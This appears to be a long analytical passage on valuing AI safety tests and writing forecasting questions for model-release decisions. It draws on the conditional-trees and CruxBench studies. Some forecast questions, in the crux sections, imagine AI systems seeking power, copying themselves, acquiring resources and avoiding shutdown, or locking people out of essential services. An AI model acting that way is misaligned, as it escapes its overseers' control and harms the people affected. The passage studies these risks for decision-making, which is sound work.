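| 10% | 100 | 30% | Release | 7 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 300 | 10% | Either | 27 | 18.9 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 3% | Hold | 27 | 4.9 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 0.6% | Hold | 27 | 0 |

The test is worth most when the owner's belief is close to the action threshold, because the result is then most likely to change the choice. With a loss of 500, the test is worth something only if the chance of danger is between about 0.8 and 22 percent. Below that range, the company would release the model even if the test flagged it, and above that range, it would hold the model even if the test cleared it.

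In the bottom rows, as the loss from a dangerous model rises from 300 to 5,000, the value of the test falls from 18.9 to zero, although perfect information is still worth 27. When a mistake would cause a very large loss, the owner needs a more accurate test before a clear result can justify a release.

### Guessed losses

Nobody can measure the loss from releasing a dangerous AI model as precisely as the example assumes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes its model of harm as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but argues that such a model is generally more helpful than none. Even in medicine, the EVPI can depend on a value judgement. *Cost-effectiveness of combined veno-arterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and Impella support* (2026), which examines a treatment for a severe form of heart failure, calculates an EVPI of €4,700 per patient if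 a year of healthy life is worth €80,000, and €11,900 if it is worth €100,000.

A rough range for the loss is often enough to decide whether to buy a test. If the strong test costs 5 units and the chance of danger is 10 percent, the test is worth buying at any loss between about 126 and 995. An owner who is confident that the loss lies in that range does not need an exact estimate such as 500. If the plausible losses extend well beyond that range, the owner could look for a more accurate or cheaper test.

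According to the safety case, evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf". In the example, entering a loss of 5,000 instead of 500 to be on the safe side would lead the company to hold every such model and to conclude that the strong test is worthless. It would then never learn which models it was holding back needlessly.

The company should also check the assumption that holding the model removes the harm, because attackers may already have an adequate substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) includes this case in its model of when to release AI weights. If holding removes only half the harm in the example, the expected loss from holding is 30 + 25 = 55, compared with 50 from releasing. The threshold rises to 12 percent, and the company should release the model unless a test result justifies holding it.

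### Rare catastrophes

An average loss can come mostly from an outcome that nobody has observed. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs 100 in 99 percent of cases and 40,100 in the other 1 percent, when it leads to a catastrophe. The average is 500, as before, but about 80 percent of it comes from the catastrophe. If the true chance of catastrophe is 0.5 percent, the average loss is 300 and the company has no reason to prefer holding to releasing. If it is 2 percent, the average loss is 900 and the threshold falls to 3.3 percent. Testing the model is unlikely to show which chance is correct, because that depends on what people would do with the model and how well society would respond.

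When the possible loss is large, a decision also needs more evidence than most tests can supply. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers an owner who begins with even odds that a model is dangerous and for whom missing a danger is 100 times as bad as a needless delay. The test must distinguish a model with a given rate of harmful answers from one with half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the owner needs 915 prompts with no harmful answers before releasing the model, and if it is 1 in 10,000, the owner needs 92,097. Kaur audited eight sets of tests and found them large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

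Kaur recommends looking for tests that better distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, because adding prompts soon becomes impractical. If an attack method drew harmful output from 90 percent of dangerous models and only 10 percent of safe ones, three independent attempts that drew none would be enough for the same owner. Those rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to establish for harms that have never happened. For the largest losses, an owner may do better to set a limit on acceptable risk, or to spend the money on safeguards, than to rely on a calculation in which one guess determines the answer.

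### Disputed probabilities

People who disagree about the chance of danger will also disagree about the value of a test, and averaging their beliefs can be misleading. Suppose one adviser puts the chance at 1 percent and another at 30 percent. The strong test is worth 0.8 to the first adviser and nothing to the second. At their average belief of 15.5 percent, it is worth 8.2. A committee that averages their beliefs could therefore buy a test that neither adviser thinks is worth buying.

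It is better to calculate the value separately for each belief. A more accurate test, with a sensitivity and specificity of 99 percent, would be worth 4.4 units to the adviser who puts the risk at 1 percent and 19.4 to the one who puts it at 30 percent, because the first would hold the model after a flag and the second would release it after a clear result. If the test cost 4 units, they could agree to buy it without first agreeing on how dangerous the model is likely to be.

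When there are more unknowns, an analyst can repeat the whole calculation with inputs that reflect the disagreement about them. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theory model of decisions to release advanced AI, measures how much its panel's estimates differ. For each new AI model, it draws 150 sets of inputs from that spread and solves the release decision for each set. The disagreement hardly matters to the decision if the same option is best in nearly all of them. If the best option changes often, the inputs that change it are good candidates for research.

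### Owners who do not act on expected loss

All of these calculations assume that the owner will act on the result. *Value of Information Choices that Influence Estimates* (Koffijberg, Rothery and colleagues, 2018), a review of 79 papers on the method, notes that analysts generally assume people will implement new findings fully and at once, which is usually unrealistic. If the company in the example would release a cleared model only half the time, and otherwise withhold it out of habit, the strong test is worth 7.45 instead of 14.9.

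Some organisations collect readings more often than they can act on them. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) describes a company whose AI agent interviews job candidates. Reviewers scored the agent in 14 batches, about two weeks apart, but the company made only three updates that changed the agent's behaviour in production, and none between 12 April and 16 July. Zhang and Esposito estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that a score becomes too old to be useful after about five weeks. The company could still have used the late April scores to plan later repairs, but by July those scores would have been a poor guide to how well the agent was working.

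An owner can also misread a result. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that useful information can lead to worse decisions when people count the same evidence twice. Suppose a test with a sensitivity of 50 percent and a specificity of 70 percent clears the company's model. The chance of danger falls to 7.4 percent, and the company should still hold. If an outside report then repeats the result and the company treats it as new evidence, its estimate falls to 5.4 percent and it releases the model. A company that consistently made this mistake would be 4.6 units per model worse off with the test than without it. Blackwell's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to people who interpret each signal correctly.

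A test that has no value to a careful owner may still reduce losses by restraining a careless one. For example, an executive might release the model unless a test flags it, even though holding it has the lower expected loss. Without a test, the expected loss is 50. The weak test reduces it to 37.3 because the executive holds the flagged models. A rule requiring the company to hold every such model would reduce it further, to 30, without any test.

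Finally, the owner may not bear all of the harm. Koffijberg and colleagues point out that the value of research can depend on whether the analyst takes the viewpoint of a company or of society. Suppose that of the 500 units lost by releasing a dangerous model, the company would bear only 200. Its action threshold is then 15 percent, so without a test it will release the model. A flag from the strong test would change that choice, and the company would pay up to 10.9 for the test. But the test would reduce the total loss, including harm to other people, from 50 to 15.1, a gain of 34.9. If the test cost 20, the company would not buy it, but a regulator would have good reason to require it, or a funder to pay for it.

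## Finding candidate indicators by asking what would change experts' forecasts

Someone has to propose an indicator before an owner can calculate what it is worth. One way to find candidates is to ask experts which future events would change their minds about a risk. The Forecasting Research Institute turned this idea into a procedure called *conditional trees*. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They call this long-run question the *ultimate question*. A *crux* is a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's forecast on the ultimate question.

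### From an interview to a ranked list

The procedure starts with an interview of about an hour. The interviewer asks for the interviewee's probability of extinction, which the team defined as a human population below 5,000 at some time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. The interviewee then thinks of events that would signal a higher risk at successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, and selects a few for closer analysis. Each event must seem at least 10 percent likely, sometimes assuming that an earlier one has happened. For each event, the interviewee gives a *conditional forecast*, which is the probability of extinction if the event occurs. The events and their probabilities form the tree.

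Most of these events were too vague to judge later whether they had happened, so a team of question writers made them precise. One interviewee imagined AI locking many people out of an important administrative system, followed by an inadequate response. The final question resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in any country do one of five things, such as freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of the population for over a year or keeping at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens out of a national election. It does not require the response to be inadequate. The writers compared several wordings of each question and looked for cases where a wording would give a misleading answer. They also changed numerical cut-offs when one answer seemed almost certain, because forecasters learn little from such a question.

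A separate group then estimates how likely each event is and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The probability of extinction if the event does not happen follows from these two numbers and the forecaster's starting estimate. The forecaster's three estimates must be consistent. Someone who puts extinction at 1 percent cannot also give a 10 percent chance to an event that would raise it to 20 percent, because that event alone would contribute 2 percentage points. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often made this mistake at first, and their survey prompted people to revise such answers.

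The last step ranks the questions by how much each answer should change the forecasters' beliefs.

### Measuring a change in belief

The ranking uses the belief-based value of information and measures uncertainty about the ultimate question as *entropy*, which for a probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 1 bit when *p* is 50 percent and zero when the outcome is certain. If a crux has a probability *q* of resolving "yes", and the forecast would move to *p*₁ after a "yes" and *p*₀ after a "no", the expected reduction in entropy is

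*H*(*p*) − *qH*(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*)*H*(*p*₀).

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent. A crux has a 20 percent chance of resolving "yes", which would raise the forecast to 30 percent, while a "no" would lower it to 5 percent. Forecasts of 10, 30 and 5 percent have entropies of 0.469, 0.881 and 0.286 bits, so resolving the crux would reduce entropy by an expected 0.469 − 0.2 × 0.881 − 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.064 bits. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.469 bits. The crux therefore provides 13.6 percent of the maximum reduction, and McCaslin and colleagues rank questions by this percentage.

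Another route to the same number is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far a new belief *p*′ is from the old one:

*p*′ log₂(*p*′ / *p*) + (1 − *p*′) log₂((1 − *p*′) / (1 − *p*)).

In the example, it is 0.222 bits after a "yes" and 0.024 bits after a "no", and the weighted average is again 0.064 bits. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) prove in *CruxBench* that the two averages always match if the forecaster's possible new beliefs average out to the old one.

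For a single answer, the two measures can differ sharply. In the example, a "yes" makes a forecaster who was fairly confident of safety much less sure, so entropy rises by 0.412 bits and the answer registers as a loss of information. The divergence is never negative, so it is more convenient when only one of the two possible answers can be observed.

### What the 2024 study found

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three *superforecasters*, generalist forecasters with a strong record of accuracy. The interviews led to 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and later about 20 minutes on each one in a shortlist. Eleven experts each rated a few of the shortlisted questions. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25 percent, and the experts put it at 16.8 percent.

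The table shows how informative each group found six of the questions, as a percentage of the maximum. The last question comes from a forecasting platform.

| Question | Date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI unintentionally kill over a million people, with no effective global response? | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| Do AI systems lock many people out of money, voting, travel or other essentials? | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
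| Do developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power? | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Do experts expect pathogens that could cause extinction to become feasible and cheap? | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Is there still no AI system that is both highly capable and reliably aligned with human aims? | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Does AI match human intelligence? | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters rate ten of the most popular AI questions on the platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = .025). Among questions resolving later, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .10).

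The comparison is biased towards the interviews, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, whether or not the answers bear on extinction risk. One popular question, about language models playing chess, scored zero. By contrast, most of the interview questions had reached the shortlist partly because the same eight superforecasters, or colleagues standing in for the experts, rated them highly in the quick round. The result is good evidence that a deliberate search finds more informative questions than popularity does, but not that hour-long interviews work better than a quicker deliberate search, such as asking one expert to write ten questions.

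The order of the individual questions is much less certain, and none of the differences between their average scores was statistically significant. The score of 3.55 percent for the question about AI locking people out comes mostly from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. The question scored 25 percent of the maximum for that person and averaged about 0.5 percent for the other seven. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers in the average because one unusual respondent in such a small group may represent a real faction.

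The quick round was also a poor filter. It eliminated the question about a million deaths, which scored highest with the superforecasters after the team restored it. A question about AI making purchases on its own, which the team had picked at random from the bottom half, came second among the experts' 2030 questions. Writing fewer questions would probably be a better way to save money on this procedure than spending only a minute rating each of many.

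The experts found the later questions far more informative. Those resolving between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9 percent of the maximum, compared with 0.63 percent for those resolving by 2030 (*p* = .043). This is another problem for decision owners, because an answer in 2070 comes too late for almost any choice a company or government faces now.

Several early signs together could be more informative than any one of them. Seven superforecasters gave forecasts for all 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions. Their average probability of extinction, which was 0.94 percent by then, would rise about elevenfold if all four events happened and fall by about 70 percent if none did. These figures depend on people's ability to make conditional forecasts many decades ahead, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of two years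 or less.

### Informative questions that change no decision

Even if the ultimate question bears strongly on present policy, the events that best predict it need not be relevant to policy, because a forecast can change a great deal without crossing the owner's action threshold. McCaslin and colleagues argue instead that these events must be relevant.

The crux above could change the decision of the company that would hold its model at a 10 percent chance of danger. The company would lose 500 units from a dangerous release and 30 from caution, so it holds the model when the chance of danger is above 6 percent. A "yes" would raise its estimate to 30 percent, and it would still hold the model. A "no" would lower the estimate to 5 percent, and it would release the model at an expected loss of 25 instead of 30. The crux has an 80 percent chance of saving 5 units, so its decision value is 4. If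 the loss from caution were 200, the threshold would be 40 percent. The company would then release the model at 5, 10 or 30 percent, so the crux would have no decision value.

A less informative crux can be more valuable. A second crux might have only a 2 percent chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would raise the estimate to 60 percent, while a "no" would lower it to about 9 percent.

| | Information | Decision value if caution costs 30 | Decision value if caution costs 200 |
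|---|---|---|---|
| First crux (30% or 5%) | 0.064 bits | 4 | 0 |
| Second crux (60% or 9%) | 0.023 bits | 0 | 2 |

Ranking by bits would put the first crux at the top of both companies' lists, so the second company would pay for the wrong one.

Scores expressed as a percentage of the maximum can mislead an owner further, because they reward proportional changes in small probabilities. Relative to the starting uncertainty, a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts for about six times as much as a move from 15 to 18 percent. But if the event would cause a loss of 500 units, the first move raises the expected loss by 0.5 units and the second raises it by 15.

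Conditional trees are still a good way to generate candidates, because people who have thought about a risk for years can name warning signs that an owner would miss. But the interview should start from an outcome that matters to the owner's decision, such as serious misuse of a particular model within two years. The team should then check whether either answer to a crux would move the forecast across the owner's threshold.

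### What concerned and sceptical people want to know

The institute also looked for cruxes among people who strongly disagree. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 experts concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

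For the concerned group, the most informative questions resolving by 2030 were whether respected alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems do what people intend) would change their views on the risk, and whether major powers would go to war. The sceptics' top question was whether superforecasters would change their views. They also wanted to know whether technologies capable of causing extinction were coming.

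A change in trusted peers' views is an awkward indicator, even though it is reasonable to expect them to notice important evidence. The change comes after the evidence that caused it, and an owner who sees only the new forecast still has to find out what changed.

One question that was fairly informative to both sides was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25 percent chance and the median sceptic 1 percent. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe about tenfold, to 1 percent. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

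This is partly because a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever moving above 1 percent. Similarly, a decision owner who starts at 0.12 percent and would act at 6 percent can expect at most a 2 percent chance that any indicator, however good, will raise their estimate that far.

The two groups also agreed on much of what near-term indicators track. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Measurements of AI progress alone are therefore unlikely to settle their dispute.

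Six questions had no value for the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average more than 4 percent and whether the government would require tests of AI models before release. A testing requirement would matter a great deal to a company planning a release, but the question scored zero because neither group thought they could learn much about the chance of catastrophe from the answer.

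Nobody can score most of these forecasts yet, because the Forecasting Research Institute expected the majority of the questions to resolve in 2030, although events could settle some earlier. The question most likely to have been settled early is whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems, to which the concerned group gave a median probability of 10 percent and the sceptics 20 percent. AI systems have since solved well-known open problems, so the answer is probably "yes" if the results meet the question's exact criteria. But this crux captured only 0.29 percent of the maximum for the median concerned participant and nothing for the median sceptic, so by their own account it should hardly change their minds about catastrophe.

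For some cruxes, the direction of the change is in doubt. In the conditional-trees study, the experts would on average become 1.9 times as worried about extinction if AI locked many people out of essential services. Will Aldred, a reader of the study's summary, objected that such a warning might reduce the risk by leading governments and companies to take it more seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute replied with the caution that only four to six experts had answered each question, and added that the concerned group in the other project would become less worried after a series of increasingly deadly AI incidents. Rosenberg and colleagues list two versions of that question. If the incidents happened, the concerned group's median forecast would be 17 percent under one version and 37 percent under the other, compared with about 23 percent under either if they did not. An owner should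 find out why the forecasts differ before using such an event as an indicator, because a reading that could mean either more danger or less is not a clear guide to action.

### Asking AI models for cruxes

Interviewing 24 people and writing 75 questions takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do part of it. Dai and colleagues built CruxBench to test how well models find informative questions. They took 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where the price of a bet reflects the probability that traders give to an outcome. For each question, a model received up to ten news articles and proposed a crux that should resolve within a set period of at most 30 days. Another AI model then determined the answer and when it became known. Dai and colleagues compared the average market price in the 24 hours before that time with the average in the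 24 hours after it, and converted the change into bits with the Kullback–Leibler formula. Cruxes that could not be resolved scored zero.

They tested eight models, the strongest of which were leading models in early 2026. The table compares four of them with two reference points. One is the average over all hours in the period, which is the score a crux with random timing would get. The other is the largest movement, identified in hindsight.

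| Source of the timing | Average score in bits | Average price change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 1.9 |
| Random time | 0.007 | 1.9 |
| Largest movement in hindsight | 0.129 | 13.1 |

Only the top three models did significantly better than random timing, even without correcting for the eight comparisons. Their advantage in price terms was less than one percentage point. The hindsight figure is not a realistic goal, because many large movements come from surprises that nobody could have asked about in advance.

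The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with an index of the models' general capability. This suggests that newer models would do better, though eight models are too few to establish the relationship precisely. More capable models' cruxes also tended to be more useful to other forecasters. When Dai and colleagues gave three separate AI forecasters the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the forecasters' average squared error on the market questions fell from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped less than its score would suggest, apparently because many were about announcements and statements of intent rather than concrete actions.

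The cruxes were weak tests of whether an event would happen. Across all eight models, the answer to a crux was "yes" in 32 percent of cases where the market's event eventually happened and in 30 percent of cases where it did not. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 44 and 32 percent. Some cruxes may have been more informative than these figures suggest, because a "yes" can also make an event less likely, and pooling the two kinds of crux hides their information. Still, a company would need much stronger signals for most release decisions. For now, it is safer to have a model suggest questions for experts to choose from than to let it choose an indicator alone.

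### What a price movement can show

When a price jumps just after an event, traders have probably learned something they consider relevant. In October 2025, the price of a bet that items stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year rose from about 24 to 43 percent when French authorities announced two arrests. Claude Opus 4.6 had generated a crux about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, which scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1 had generated one about whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, and that crux scored only 0.002 bits. An owner choosing between two similar indicators should therefore ask which one will reveal the news first.

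The crux may not have caused the movement, since other news may have arrived in the same two days. A vague question can also score as well as a well-chosen one with the same timing. When the pop group NewJeans announced its return in November 2025, GPT-5.4's question about formal talks to restart group activities and Llama 3.3's question about whether the members would make any public statement about their plans both scored 0.50 bits.

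A small price movement is just as hard to interpret. About 64 percent of the cruxes resolved "no" because nothing happened before the deadline. Traders can lower their estimates a little each day as a deadline approaches, so the price may barely move on the final day even if the absence of the event was informative. Since only one answer occurs, nobody sees how far the price would have moved after the other. Dai and colleagues therefore treat their scores as averages across a model's cruxes and warn against reading a single movement as the value of one crux.

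Prices also reflect traders' beliefs, which may be wrong. On average, the prices in this dataset neither overreacted nor underreacted to news, but all the questions came from markets with substantial trading and outcomes known by March 2026. A market on human extinction by 2100 would have no such record, and could never pay people who correctly bet that extinction would happen. For risks of that kind, an owner has to rely on what forecasters say they would believe, or choose a nearer outcome so that the market's accuracy can be checked in time to be useful.

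## Writing forecasting questions that bear on a choice

A forecast can be accurate without helping the decision owner choose. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a panel of experts to rate topics for research on AI forecasting, and the panel rated how to make forecasts guide action among the highest priorities. Whether a forecast helps depends heavily on how the question is worded. The decision record already contains most of what a question writer needs: the options, the date of the choice and a rough estimate of how bad each mistake would be.

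### What a single probability leaves out

In Sarma and colleagues' example of an event with a 20 percent chance, the official needs to know how much an action would change that chance. Suppose the event is a major cyberattack, and a precaution is worth taking only if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 6 percentage points. The official should take the precaution if it would lower the chance to 5 percent, but not if it would lower it only to 19 percent. A forecast of 20 percent is consistent with either effect, so Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, such as how AI capabilities would develop under different investment or diplomatic policies.

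A single probability also includes the forecasters' guess about what the official will do. If they think the chance of an attack is 12 percent without the precaution and 2 percent with it, and they are 90 percent sure the official will take it, their overall forecast is 3 percent. An official who sees 3 percent and decides the precaution is unnecessary will face a risk of 12 percent.

### From the decision record to the question

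Imagine a company that must choose on 1 March 2027 whether to offer a new model to everyone or, for the first six months, only to customers it has vetted. Vetting would cost 6 million dollars in lost sales, and a serious cyberattack carried out with the model's help would cause a loss of 100 million. Vetting is therefore worthwhile if

chance of attack with open release − chance of attack with vetting > 6 / 100, or 6 percentage points.

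This is the same calculation as for the action threshold, applied to the reduction in risk because vetting would not prevent every attack.

Someone at the company proposes the forecasting question "Will a model score above 90% on benchmark X by 2027?" Benchmark X is a test of hacking skill. The table shows how the company could improve the question in four steps.

| Change | Question after the change |
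|---|---|
| Name the model and the test conditions | Will our new model score above 90% on benchmark X, with its safeguards off, by 2027? |
| Move the cut-off to where the choice changes | Will it score above 75%? |
| Set a date before the choice | Will it score above 75% in tests that finish by 15 February 2027? |
| Ask for the outcome under each option | If it scores above 75% and we release it to everyone on 1 March, what is the chance that criminals use it in an attack that causes at least $100 million in damage by 31 August? What is the chance if we release it only to vetted customers? |

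The original question could resolve "yes" because of another company's model, which would not settle what this company should do with its own. The 90 percent cut-off was just a round number. To find a better one, the company could ask forecasters how much vetting would reduce the risk at several scores. If they say 1 percentage point at a score of 60 percent, 6 points at 75 percent and 20 points at 90 percent, the company's choice changes at 75 percent.

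"By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, and under the second reading the answer could come months after the release. A result by 15 February would arrive in time. If the vetting system takes two months to build, a December forecast of the score is also useful, because the company would have to start work before the test.

The last two questions concern what happens after the choice, so they will resolve later, but the forecasts must arrive by 1 March. The company can use the score to identify which situation it is in, then use the forecasts to decide how to respond. It should vet its customers if forecasters put the chance of an attack at 30 percent with open release and 15 percent with vetting, but not if they put the chances at 8 and 5 percent.

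Asking about both options can also improve the forecasts. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes an expert who first gives an event a 10 percent chance, then estimates how likely a related development is and how likely the event would be with and without it. Together, those estimates imply a 13 percent chance.

### Why a conditional forecast is not an estimate of an effect

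Both questions in the final pair assume the same test score. If the company left the score out, accurate forecasts could make vetting look harmful.

Suppose the model has a 20 percent chance of scoring above 75 percent, and vetting customers would halve the chance of an attack whatever the score. Suppose also that forecasters expect the company to vet customers 90 percent of the time if the score is high and 10 percent of the time if it is low.

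| | Chance of attack with open release | Chance of attack with vetting |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 30% | 15% |
| Low score | 2% | 1% |
| Either score, if a coin toss decides whether to vet | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Either score, if the company decides as forecasters expect | 2.8% | 10.7% |

The last row gives the correct answers to the two questions when they leave out the score. Vetting appears to raise the risk from 2.8 to 10.7 percent, because the company mostly vets customers when the model is dangerous.

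*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who is convinced that a mask mandate would save lives may still predict more deaths if the government adopts one, because governments are more likely to adopt mandates when many people are dying.

The same problem affects *decision markets*, in which people bet on an outcome under each option and get their money back if the owner chooses a different one. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* gives the example of two markets, one on whether war would follow if the United States moved troops and one on whether war would follow if it did not. The paper lists "decision selection bias" among the potential problems. A government might move troops because it already expects a war, so a higher price in the first market would not show that moving them makes war more likely.

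Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* compares such markets to observational studies, in which researchers record what people do without assigning them to a treatment. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on a proposal to choose policies with decision markets, uses vitamin D as an example. People with high levels are about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer, thinner and more active. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

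### Asking about the effect

One remedy, suggested by Dynomight, is to make some decisions at random. An organisation could announce that it will settle 5 percent of its choices by a random draw, count only the bets on those choices, and refund all other bets. Traders would then know that whenever their bets count, the choice was random and so is not evidence about the danger. The organisation could use the market prices to make the other 95 percent of its choices itself.

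The organisation would have to obey the draw, and few people would accept a lottery that might result in publishing a dangerous model's weights. A company could more reasonably randomise which low-risk customers it monitors first. The draw also gives only an average effect unless traders know the test score. In the example, vetting lowers the risk from a high-scoring model by 15 points, but the average reduction is only 3.8 points. That is below the company's 6-point cut-off, so a company that knew only the average would never vet anyone.

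Question writers can avoid this bias by stating the reasons for the choice in each question. If both questions specify a high score, the forecasts are 30 and 15 percent, and the company can see that it should vet its customers. This works only for reasons the question writer knows about. If the company also vets customers when its engineers notice something worrying that the benchmark does not measure, the forecasts will still be biased. The company can reduce the bias by showing forecasters, before they answer, all the evidence it will use to decide.

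The most direct approach is to ask what would happen if the owner adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend this wording in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* because forecasters then don't have to consider why the owner adopted the policy. They give the example of a steep carbon tax, which might work well but look useless in a conditional forecast because forecasters expect governments to pass one only after Florida is under water.

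They also recommend comparing policies by the absolute reduction in risk per dollar. Halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 prevents 100 times as much expected harm as halving a risk of 1 in 100,000, if the two outcomes would be equally harmful.

For most AI decisions, it is probably best to state the available evidence and then ask directly about the effect of each option. The disadvantage is that nobody can check the estimated effect against an outcome, because nobody will observe what would have happened under the option the owner rejected.

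### Questions that nobody can score in time

Questions about outcomes decades away have a similar disadvantage, because forecasters will not learn whether they were right in time to improve, and an organiser cannot reward them for accuracy. One response is *reciprocal scoring*, in which the organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

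The teams could also agree on an answer without doing the work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century, so they could all say zero. Honest work is the only stable outcome if the forecasters know that at least one of them always works hard and believe that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer.

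The second assumption is doubtful for the largest AI risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, for example, the concerned participants and the sceptics still disagreed widely after eight weeks. With groups like these, reciprocal scoring would reward people partly for guessing how many sceptics were on the other team.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions about topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, all answerable within a month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first could win prizes for accuracy, the second for closeness to superforecasters' forecasts, and the third by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which took account of the full range of outcomes each person considered possible, the second group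 did slightly worse than the first (*p* = .03). This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but it does not establish that their forecasts for 2100 would be accurate.

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues also asked two teams of skilled forecasters how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies very similarly (a correlation of 0.83). They expected the largest benefit from a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent more than 40,000 deaths that year.

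Agreement among the forecasters did not guarantee accuracy. Their median estimate of total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the country reported almost 379,000. Later studies supported some of their policy ranking, including the low rankings of contact tracing and bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. But the forecasters thought a stay-at-home order would be the most effective single policy, and several studies have found only weak evidence that such orders work better than other measures. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

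Reciprocal scoring is therefore more useful for getting careful estimates quickly than for settling a dispute. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using it alongside ordinary questions that resolve within a few years, so that forecasters get some feedback from events as well as from each other.

### Forecasts of biological risk and safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* applies conditional questions to one of the most serious AI risks. For the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether deliberately or by accident. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which language models had gained various abilities, and for scenarios with safeguards.

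| Scenario | Experts' median annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The test in the second row is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, compared OpenAI's o3 model with teams of virologists and found that it had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

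Sarma and colleagues describe a similar mistake in an earlier forecasting project, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a mathematics benchmark. An owner with a plan for when AI reaches a certain level should have the plan ready well before forecasters expect AI to reach that level.

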